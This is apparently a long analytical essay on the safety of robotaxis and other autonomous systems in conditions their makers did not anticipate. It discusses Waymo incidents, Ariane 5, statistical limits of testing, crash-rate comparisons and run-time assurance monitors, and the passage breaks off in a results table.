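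These explanations call for different tests. To check for a backlog, a company can simulate requests from every car in a city and measure how long its agents take to respond. To test for problems caused by a lost connection, it has to cut the link on a test track and see where the car stops. To find out whether cars reject good advice, testers need to give them correct suggestions in unusual scenes and count the refusals. Waymo could have done well on any one of these tests and still had trouble with another.

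Smith also questions whether a car that needs an answer to clear a junction qualifies as level 4, since a level 4 car cannot rely on human help for safety. He argues that level 3 may be more appropriate if the car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. SAE J3016 does not set a minimum for how safe the car's final state must be, and Smith has campaigned for four years to add one. His argument seems right for the cars in the intersections. Under his proposal, stopping there would not count as a successful fallback, even if the queue for help was long.

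### Proof, backup staff or less human contact

After the blackout, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators would be derelict if they did not now require some proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study and formerly advised the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup operations in case of a catastrophic failure. Both think companies should face additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size.

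Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, instead blamed the requirement for human contact. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service, but regulators had required a 5G connection. In his view, less human interference would make the cars safer.

Riggs has a point about lost connections. Backup agents cannot help a car they cannot reach, however many there are, so the car must be able to get out of the way by itself. Human advice also made things worse in the case of the Austin school bus. But a rule that a car must have a connection does not require it to stop in an intersection when the connection fails. The rule also does not explain the backlog, since Waymo describes the confirmations as its own precaution and has now changed them while keeping some human contact.

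Cummings's proposal would help with a backlog, but the company in the example would need well over a hundred extra agents who had almost nothing to do on a normal day. By Bainbridge's argument, they would probably be out of practice when the emergency came. Giving regular drills to staff with other jobs would be cheaper, but enough of them would still have to be available at short notice. The backup centre would also need its own electricity and network links, or the same disaster might disable both centres.

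Under Koopman's demand, the company could choose to hire more agents, reduce how often its cars request help or withdraw them from the streets sooner, but it would have to show that the result works. Drills are one way to show this. Smart Cities Dive reports a proposal that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulations of different types of emergency. A drill could include calls from the fire service as well as requests from the cars. California has also adopted a rule that companies must respond to emergency services within 30 seconds.

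Drills would still have to cover more than blackouts. On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco and left at least five Waymo cars stuck in the water. Waymo had watched the forecast, reduced its fleet and stayed in contact with the city's emergency agencies, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger said that her car stopped at a flooded junction and that the company's operators tried for half an hour before they got it into the right-hand lane. If her account is accurate, the operators were available and could reach the car, but could not move it for most of that time.

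## Why validation does not carry over to an unanticipated environment

Test drives, proofs and staffing drills each cover some range of conditions. An unanticipated environment is outside that range because its conditions were neither sampled during validation nor covered by an assumption that holds there. The argument that evidence from before deployment does not carry over to such an environment is as follows.

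1. Validation evidence supports claims only about conditions that testers sampled or that a true assumption covers.
2. Open environments contain conditions that are neither.
3. Nobody can infer how a system will behave in those conditions from how it behaved in validated ones.
4. Therefore, the evidence does not establish that the system is safe there.

Design-time validation leaves a system's safety in an unanticipated environment unproven. A robotaxi may drive safely through falling volcanic ash, but its makers cannot know this from tests in rain and fog.

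In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) criticize risk analysis methods that require engineers to identify every cause of risk at design time and install a protection against each. They consider this unrealistic because an autonomous system's environment is too complex. They also hold that simulation and testing are the only feasible way to assess a whole system, so they want better tests.

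### Ariane 5 and the first premise

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. Its navigation software was practically the same as Ariane 4's, which had worked well. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one number that became too large.

The software included a routine for aligning the navigation unit before lift-off. The routine served no purpose in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because earlier Ariane rockets had needed this to restart a countdown quickly after a short hold. The routine calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 had a much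 higher horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit.

The conversion failed, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit, which had identical hardware and software, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read a diagnostic message from the primary unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

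Engineers had considered this type of error. They found seven variables that could cause it and protected four, leaving three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin, but for the horizontal bias this was not true on Ariane 5's trajectory. The successful Ariane 4 flights were good evidence that the software worked at Ariane 4's speeds, but not that it would work at the higher speeds Ariane 5 reached at the same point in its flight.

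A defender of design-time validation can object that ordinary testing would have prevented the accident, and the Inquiry Board agrees. Engineers could have exposed the fault by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated signals that matched Ariane 5's predicted flight. They did not run this test because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The simulations of complete flights used software models instead of the real units.

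The objection is right about the Ariane 5 accident. The trajectory was known, so the accident is an example of poor validation and doesn't support the claim that some conditions are impossible to foresee. But the first premise is consistent with better tests producing better evidence. The missing test would have helped because it would have sampled the new conditions.

Engineers can also justify conclusions about conditions they never tested, as when they test a valve only at the extremes of its temperature range. The premise allows for this because they rely on a true assumption about how valves respond to temperature.

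### Four kinds of unanticipated environment

The second premise is false for some environments. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can work out every possible interaction between a lift or a thermostat and its surroundings. They cannot do this for a chess program, which has to adapt to its opponent's moves. A street lacks even the fixed set of pieces and rules that chess has.

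An environment may be unanticipated because it contains a factor that nobody listed. On 4 July 2026, at least two Waymo cars drove over exploding fireworks in San Francisco, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, which relays a New York Times report. If the company's test scenarios included no lit fireworks on the road, the test results did not show what the cars would do when they encountered them.

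Familiar factors can also occur in new combinations. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflections of red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. The car may have encountered thousands of children, raincoats and red lights, but never all of them together. The collision that led to Waymo's recall over police directions also involved two ordinary things at once, an officer's signal and an obstructed view. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, observes that failures tend to lie undetected in unusual combinations of conditions.

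Third, the world may change after the tests. A delivery robot that needs 12 seconds to cross a road may pass its tests in spring, when the pedestrian light lasts 14 seconds, but become unsafe in summer, when the town shortens the light to 10.

Some conditions are harmless to one machine but overwhelm many at once, as the San Francisco blackout did when hundreds of cars needed help from the same remote staff. The robotaxi jams of 4 July were similar. Entrepreneur reports that more than 100,000 people packed the city's waterfront for the fireworks and that some were stuck behind the cars for more than three hours. Ariane 5 had the same problem on a smaller scale, since a backup unit helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the main one.

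More testing would help with some of these conditions, because enough miles will eventually reveal most unlisted factors and many new combinations. But a test in spring cannot cover a change that the town makes to a traffic light in summer, and a test with one car cannot reveal a traffic jam of fifty cars.

The best objection to the second premise is that engineers don't need a complete list if they use general rules, because one rule can cover thousands of situations that nobody has thought of. For example, a car that stops for any solid object in its path doesn't have to distinguish a mattress from a fallen statue.

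Such rules leave far fewer conditions uncovered, but they still have gaps. A rule about solid objects does not cover deep water, and stopping is the wrong response on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station. Engineers can add exceptions, but only for cases they anticipate.

Companies may also call a condition unforeseeable when they did not prepare for it. In a July letter quoted by Entrepreneur, a federal regulator wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", and that seems right. Supporting the premise therefore requires an estimate of how much a diligent company would still miss.

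### Estimating how many situations remain unseen

Statisticians have a way to estimate this without listing the missing situations. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking codes. After a test drive of n miles, testers sort the situations they met into kinds and count the kinds that occurred exactly once. If there are N₁ of these, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of meeting a new kind in the next mile is

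N₁ / n

The estimate works because kinds that appeared once are the best available clue to those that narrowly failed to appear. Suppose kind i occurs at an average rate of pᵢ per mile. The probability that it does not occur in n miles is e^(−pᵢn), so the expected rate at which unseen kinds will turn up is

Σ pᵢe^(−pᵢn)

The probability that kind i occurs exactly once is npᵢe^(−pᵢn). Summing this over all kinds gives the expected value of N₁, and dividing that by n gives the same sum as before.

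If testers saw 40 kinds of situation exactly once in 2 million miles, the chance of meeting a new kind in the next mile is 40 / 2,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. At that rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would meet about 80 new kinds in its first week. Waymo has reported driving more than that.

Most of these situations would probably be harmless, such as a horse facing backwards in a trailer. The weekly number would also fall as the fleet encountered more kinds of situation. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort situations, since a tester who counts every carnival costume as a separate kind will find many more kinds that occurred once. It is therefore most useful for comparing test programmes that sort situations in the same way.

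The calculation also assumes that each pᵢ is the same in service as it was in the test. A fleet that tested in Phoenix may have a low estimate because it has encountered nearly everything that happens there. If the company moves the fleet to Minneapolis, snow ploughs and frozen lane markings become common, but the estimate stays the same because the company calculated it from the Phoenix record. The same is true if Phoenix changes, for instance if the city allows a new type of electric scooter. The estimate measures how incomplete the sample is for an unchanged environment, so it covers only two of the four kinds of unanticipated environment: unlisted factors and new combinations.

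### Koopman's heavy tail

Companies often improve a self-driving car by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the problem and driving on. Philip Koopman argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that this process may never make a car safe enough if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution. In such a distribution, many kinds of events are each very rare but together account for much of the danger.

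Two hypothetical fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The first fleet's surprises come in 10 kinds, each occurring once per 10 million miles. After 100 million miles, every kind has occurred about ten times, and engineers have almost certainly had the chance to fix them all.

The second fleet faces 100,000 equally likely kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. After 100 million miles, its engineers have also dealt with about 100 surprises, nearly all of different kinds, but have removed only 0.1 per cent of the danger. Halving the danger would take about 69 billion miles of driving, or more than 300 years at 4 million miles a week.

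This example assumes that every fix works the first time, but Waymo's experience with closed freeway lanes suggests that some do not. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software again on 6 November and that three more cars entered such lanes a few days later.

A growing fleet also meets rare events more often. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, relays Koopman's point that very rare events become visible when a company puts ten times as many cars on the road. Even if the risk per mile is no higher, an event that used to happen every ten years now happens every year. Entrepreneur reports that Waymo's fleet has grown fivefold to nearly 4,000 cars, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting new situations as the company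 expands to 15 US cities.

Machine learning does not automatically solve the problem, because training does very little to remove a rare failure, even one that happens every time the same scene recurs. Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error, and Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, points out that a failure with probability p adds only about p to that average. Mobileye concludes that a long average time between failures is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

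Koopman's argument is weaker if one fix can deal with many kinds of surprise. A car that learns to slow down near any group of people behaving oddly may be ready for parades, street fights and film shoots. Koopman expects engineers to benefit from generalizing from road data to whole classes of unusual situations. In the second fleet, fixes that each covered 1,000 kinds of surprise would remove most of the danger within 100 million miles.

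A company could investigate whether real roads are more like the first or the second fleet by plotting N₁/n for dangerous situations as its mileage grows. If the curve falls quickly, fixing failures one by one is working. If it barely falls, as in the second fleet, the company needs a different approach.

### Whether learned systems generalize

The third premise seems to conflict with the purpose of machine learning, which is to handle new inputs. No two street scenes produce the same camera image, so a neural network that recognized only its training images would be useless. Networks routinely recognize pedestrians who were not in their training images, so they might be expected to cope with new conditions too.

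They sometimes do, but a low error rate on new images from familiar conditions does not predict the rate in unfamiliar ones. Suppose perception software makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of test scenes. In a new city, 95 per cent of scenes are like those in the test and 5 per cent contain snow, which the test left out. If the software's error rate in snow is e, its overall error rate in the city is

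0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × e

The test results are compatible with an overall failure rate that stays at 0.1 per cent because snow makes no difference, and with one that rises to 5.1 per cent because the software fails in every snowy scene.

Recent robot experiments have produced results near both extremes. In *π0.5: a Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence tested robots on household chores, such as tidying kitchens and bedrooms, in homes absent from the training data. A model trained on data from about 100 environments did nearly as well in the new homes as one that had also trained on data from those homes.

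In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues took simulated manipulation tasks on which robot models scored highly and changed the conditions in seven ways, such as altering the lighting. Modest changes reduced success rates from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent. The models were most sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. Rewording the instructions had little effect, but further tests suggested that this was because the models were largely ignoring them.

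These results are compatible. Physical Intelligence deliberately trained its model on a wide variety of homes, and the new homes still had ordinary kitchens and beds. The LIBERO-Plus models had learned from a much narrower set of simulated scenes. A wider range of training data probably makes generalization more likely. But a score of 95 per cent on the original tasks did not indicate that moving the camera would affect performance so much.

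By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, one of the company's newer cities. Waymo's published rates imply about 7 crashes with a reported injury over that distance, compared with about 56 for human drivers. This is good evidence that the company's technology can succeed in a new city, but weaker evidence about unanticipated conditions, because the cars use detailed maps that Waymo prepares beforehand, and Atlanta has little snow. But when Waymo extended its service to freeways, its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes despite their good record on city streets.

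Success in five varied cities makes success in a sixth more likely, so the third premise is too strong if it means that success in one environment is no evidence about another. A better version is that test results alone do not establish how the system will behave under new conditions. Engineers also need a reason to believe that the new conditions resemble the tested ones in the respects that matter, and in an unanticipated environment they do not yet know what those respects are.

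This revised premise still supports the conclusion, since evidence can make safety more likely without establishing it. Such evidence may be good enough for a delivery robot that might crush some groceries, but the standard should be higher for a car that could hit a child.

### The robotaxi crash record

Robotaxis have low crash rates although nobody listed every situation they would meet. If unanticipated conditions were as serious a problem as the argument suggests, the cars should be crashing often by now. Waymo makes this point, saying that its crash rates would not be so much lower than human drivers' unless its cars could handle many of the challenging situations that people handle.

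By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five areas without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
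| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |

These figures imply 3 crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

In 2025, Waymo's researchers published similar results in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared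 with drivers of recent car models, they had 86 and 90 per cent fewer.

Waymo took part in all of this research, so independent studies are especially valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, released one in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), still a preprint, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

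They counted 64 such crashes, including uncertain cases, in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, and Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often.

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varied between cities. Its rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than theirs in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, which are too few to support a conclusion.

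The estimated reduction in crashes also depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes 6.71 injury crashes per million miles of human driving, while the IIHS researchers calculate 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. The IIHS benchmark covers a wider region that includes Oakland. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but the difference between an 80 and a 90 per cent reduction is not very meaningful. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be about half the human rate.

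Some of the difference in injuries arises because about half the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk. This part of the reduction is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo responds that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether its cars are occupied, fell by a similar amount.

Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. They also warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major US robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for the others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes at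 all companies that report them. This comparison requires no mileage data, but it cannot show how often each company's cars crash.

The crash record shows that a car need not be dangerous just because its makers did not anticipate everything, and that many situations nobody had listed were harmless or manageable. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from the association of US state highway safety offices, says people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by a single viral video. That is the right way to judge whether Waymo's cars have so far reduced injuries on the streets they use.

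### What an average can and cannot show

The argument's conclusion is about particular conditions, but the crash record is an average over all the conditions the cars have driven in. Waymo's data leave out freeways, and its five areas have no appreciable snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately. The 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation requires a record with no deaths and a constant death rate.

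A rare condition can be very dangerous without changing the average crash rate much. Suppose Waymo's cars drive one mile in every 100,000 through a certain kind of flood, and 1 per cent of those miles end in an injury crash. Over 271.3 million miles, that would be about 2,700 flooded miles and 27 injury crashes. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes in total, so those 27 could already be among them. The cars would then be more than 2,000 times as dangerous in these floods as human drivers are on average, and Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would still be 82 per cent.

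Correlated events are even harder to judge from mileage. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals using a Poisson distribution, which treats crashes as independent. That is reasonable for ordinary collisions, but an earthquake could affect every car in a city at once. Waymo's cars have driven 82.4 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area without a major earthquake. The relevant sample size is the number of earthquakes, so driving ten times as many miles over the same period would still not have shown how the cars behave in one.

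An average also changes slowly when conditions change. Waymo combines the results of many software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. At 4 million miles a week, its cars would have about three injury crashes in a normal week. A faulty update that tripled that number would add about five crashes, and the overall reduction would still round to 82 per cent. Engineers who watched the weekly figures might notice the increase, but at first they could not easily tell it from bad luck.

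Some failures do not appear in crash statistics. For example, a car that blocks a fire engine may contribute to a death without touching anything. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found Waymo cars had disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, even though the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving.

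Knowing that a car has been safe is also different from knowing that it will be. A contribution to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* illustrates this with airliners. The US aviation regulator can confirm that most large airliners have had few accidents, but it has to decide whether to certify a new type before that type has a record. A robotaxi company is in the same position whenever it adds a city or a type of road, or makes a major software change.

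Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough through an internal process separate from its crash statistics, which it uses afterwards to check that the process works. It argues that as good results accumulate, people can be more confident that the process will work in new areas. This is a sensible use of the record, and the example of Atlanta supports it, but confidence should depend on how closely the new area resembles the old ones. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 220 million miles with 94 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Quartz. But the first of the closed-lane incidents covered by its freeway recalls happened on 11 April.

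## Run-time monitors and safe fallback behaviour

A car may meet conditions nobody tested, so its makers can also build in checks that run while it drives. When a check fails, the car switches to a simpler behaviour that engineers trust, such as braking to a stop. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and F-16 fighter aircraft have carried one such system since 2014.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a run time assurance system, saved a student pilot in May 2016. He passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As his instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

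Auto GCAS continually predicts the path of this recovery manoeuvre and starts it when the path is about to touch the terrain. It works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted, so its designers did not need to list everything that can go wrong with a pilot. A similar monitor on a robotaxi might protect people from software errors that nobody anticipated.

### A trusted backup for an unproven controller

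Run-time assurance divides control of the machine among four parts. In a robotaxi, they could work like this.

1. The primary controller proposes an action, such as keeping the current speed. It may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify.
2. The monitor predicts whether the car could still avoid a collision after taking that action.
3. The backup controller always has a simple action ready, such as braking in a straight line.
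4. The switch passes on the primary controller's command if the monitor accepts it, and the backup's command if not.

Seto and colleagues formalized this arrangement in 1998 as the Simplex architecture, a way to upgrade control software safely while the machine is running. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) applies it to unmanned aircraft. The standard calls the primary controller a complex function, meaning hardware or software that was not developed through the accepted aerospace process. The monitor, switch and backup must all meet the level of assurance required by a safety assessment. The same requirement applies to a fifth component, the input manager, which checks that incoming data are consistent before the others use them.

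The protection has a limited range, which ASTM calls its coverage. A condition is covered only if the monitor can detect the danger and the backup can deal with it. For example, a monitor that detects ice perfectly is of little use if the only backup is to brake hard.

Companies like this arrangement because it makes software updates cheaper, as engineers can change the primary controller without verifying the monitor and backup again. If they relied on test miles instead, they would, strictly speaking, have to restart the count from zero after each change. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller.

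### Switching while the car can still stop

The monitor has to act before harm becomes unavoidable. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no safety rule from the smaller set of safe states, from which the backup can keep the car from breaking one. The monitor switches to the backup when the car nears the edge of the smaller set.

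Suppose a robotaxi drives at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and its backup is to brake at a deceleration a. Braking takes v²/(2a), or about 16 metres on a dry road where a is 7 metres per second squared. On packed snow, where a may be 3, it takes 37.5 metres. The car also covers some distance before the brakes act. If this delay, τ, is half a second, the monitor must switch when the distance to the lorry falls to

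vτ + v²/(2a)

The proof that the robotaxi will stop uses this same condition, but here the car checks it while driving, using its current speed and distance. The table shows what happens if engineers set the monitor for dry roads, so that it always switches at 23.6 metres.

| Road surface | Deceleration (m/s²) | Braking distance | Distance at which the monitor should switch | Result of switching at 23.6 metres |
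|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 7 | 16.1 m | 23.6 m | The car stops just in time |
| Packed snow | 3 | 37.5 m | 45 m | It hits the lorry at 41 km/h |
| Ice | 1 | 112.5 m | 120 m | It hits the lorry at 50 km/h |

On ice, the monitor and the backup both work as designed, but the crash is almost as severe as if the car had not braked.

Engineers could set the monitor for ice all year round. At 15 metres per second, the car would then brake for any stationary vehicle less than 120 metres ahead, which would make it useless in a city. They could instead have the car estimate grip from how its wheels respond. That would help, but the estimate comes from road the car has already crossed, and ice may begin at the next bridge. Hobbs and colleagues describe a more cautious approach, in which the monitor allows for a range of possible behaviour instead of a single prediction, though someone still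 has to decide how wide that range should be.

The safe states also depend on what the machine can do. A car can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its backup may be to circle in clear air. A spacecraft can move into an orbit that keeps it away from other spacecraft. Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance, or the machine can repeatedly simulate its backup manoeuvre as it operates. Advance calculation becomes very hard for complex machines and tends to exclude many safe states. Onboard simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but its forecasts become less accurate further ahead.

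Switching back also needs care. If the car returns to its primary controller as soon as the danger has passed, it may alternate between hard braking and normal driving several times a second. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other designs avoid abrupt switching by changing the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires, for example by slowing the car slightly. This takes more computing.

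### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A monitor can also check whether the assumptions behind a design-time proof still hold. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Arnsberger et al., 2016) proves that a robot will not collide with anything while it is moving, given certain assumptions about its surroundings. In operation, a monitor compares the robot's observations with those assumptions. For instance, if the proof assumes that people walk at up to 2 metres per second and the monitor detects someone moving faster, the robot stops. The person may still bump into the stationary robot, which this definition of safety allows.

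Comparing observations with assumptions is harder when the assumption concerns the robot's own perception. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues consider an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow a pipeline and avoid obstacles. Their proof that it will do both assumes that its software measures the distance to an obstacle within a certain error. The monitor cannot check this directly because it does not have the true distance. It can only estimate how likely the assumption is to hold, using signs such as a blurred sonar image.

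Ruchkin and colleagues list six assumptions and work out when each one matters, so that a harmless violation does not lower the vehicle's confidence.

| Assumption | Matters when the software reports an obstacle | Matters when it reports none |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's current state is one that the proof covers | Yes | Yes |
| The vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts | Yes | Yes |
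| The error in the distance to the obstacle is small | Yes | No |
| The errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline are small | Yes | Yes |
| The software does not miss obstacles | No | Yes |
| The software does not report obstacles that are not there | Yes | No |

The last step is to combine the estimates. When an obstacle is reported, five assumptions matter. Suppose the monitor is 95 per cent confident in each. If they fail independently, the probability that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. If they always fail together, it is 95 per cent, and in the worst case it is 75 per cent. Murky water can cause several sonar errors at once, so multiplying the probabilities could be misleading. Ruchkin and colleagues propose to learn these dependencies from data and simulations.

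The result is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is on track, provided engineers have identified every assumption that can fail. The paper sets out a plan but does not test it. Its approach would give early warning of a strong current or cloudy water, because both affect listed assumptions. If the vehicle met a fishing net, the monitor might detect odd responses to commands, but perhaps only after the vehicle was entangled.

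### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector compares the current input with a learned component's training data and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. It does not need a list of assumptions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews the many methods for such detection.

One common way is to describe each image by a set of numbers and measure how far a new image lies from the average. The Mahalanobis distance, D, takes into account which numbers normally rise and fall together:

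D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x describes the new image, μ is the average of the training data, and Σ contains the variances and correlations. Suppose a detector uses only the brightness of the sky and of the road, which have a correlation of 0.9, and measures each in standard deviations from its average. If both are two standard deviations above average, as on a sunny day, D is about 2. If the road is two above and the sky is two below, D is about 8.9. A bright road under a dark sky, as might occur with snow at dusk, is therefore highly unusual, although each brightness is common by itself.

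Other detectors use a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A network trained to reconstruct dry streets will do badly on a flooded one, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar scene. A simpler method raises an alarm when the main network's confidence score is low, but networks can assign very high scores to inputs unlike any in their training data.

An unfamiliar input may be harmless. Hodge and colleagues cite the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under a black ceiling, but a general-purpose detector may raise an alarm. They also criticize papers that treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety.

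Missing a real hazard is worse than raising a false alarm. Black ice can look like a wet road, so a detector that checks camera images may find nothing unusual. Hodge and colleagues give a change in tyre friction as an example of a shift in how the world behaves rather than how it looks. To detect this change, the car has to compare its actual motion with its expected motion, which takes time and usually requires some skidding.

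Detecting inputs that differ only subtly from the training data remains an open problem. In one study that Hodge and colleagues describe, a large vision-language model identified such images with over 90 per cent accuracy when given only the names of the unfamiliar categories, but someone had to think of those categories in advance. Few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer give the longest possible time, which is needed to determine whether a car could brake soon enough.

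### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a car's novelty detector checks the scene once a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of ordinary scenes. At 3,600 checks an hour, it produces 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the car meets something truly new once in 100 hours, there are 360 false alarms for each real one, even if the detector never misses anything new.

A fleet of 2,500 cars with this detector would raise 150 false alarms a minute. In the earlier staffing example, 70 remote agents could answer 140 requests a minute, so they would fall behind on false alarms alone. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it.

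To raise only one false alarm for each real novelty, the detector could make only one mistake in 360,000 checks. Engineers could try requiring three alarms in a row, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so the same mistake often repeats. Waiting for the third check also takes time, and a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 30 metres between the first check and the third. A similar precaution delayed Uber's test car in Tempe by a second before its crash.

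Another solution is to make each alarm less disruptive. A car that slows by 5 km/h when a scene looks odd can tolerate many more false alarms than one that stops and calls for help. Slowing down is a sensible first response to most surprises on a city street.

The designers of Auto GCAS took false alarms so seriously that they ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They decided from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground.

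This is a narrow margin, and it suits a fighter pilot who flies low on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues point out that lift doors call for the opposite choice. Reopening when nobody is there delays the lift by a few seconds, while failing to detect a person can cause an injury. A robotaxi needs both kinds of setting, since braking hard for a plastic bag could cause a rear-end collision on a fast road but matters little in a car park.

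### Rejecting faulty commands in simulated traffic

Monitors usually check for immediate danger, but a command can be harmless at first and still prevent a car from completing its trip. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a monitor that also predicts whether a car can complete its mission. In their simulator, the car has to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its destination on limited fuel. The researchers inserted faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint.

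They compared six configurations, each in 108 runs with the same traffic and faults.

| Configuration | Missions completed | Detection rate for impossible missions | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run-time assurance | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Checks the mission rules now, without looking ahead | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
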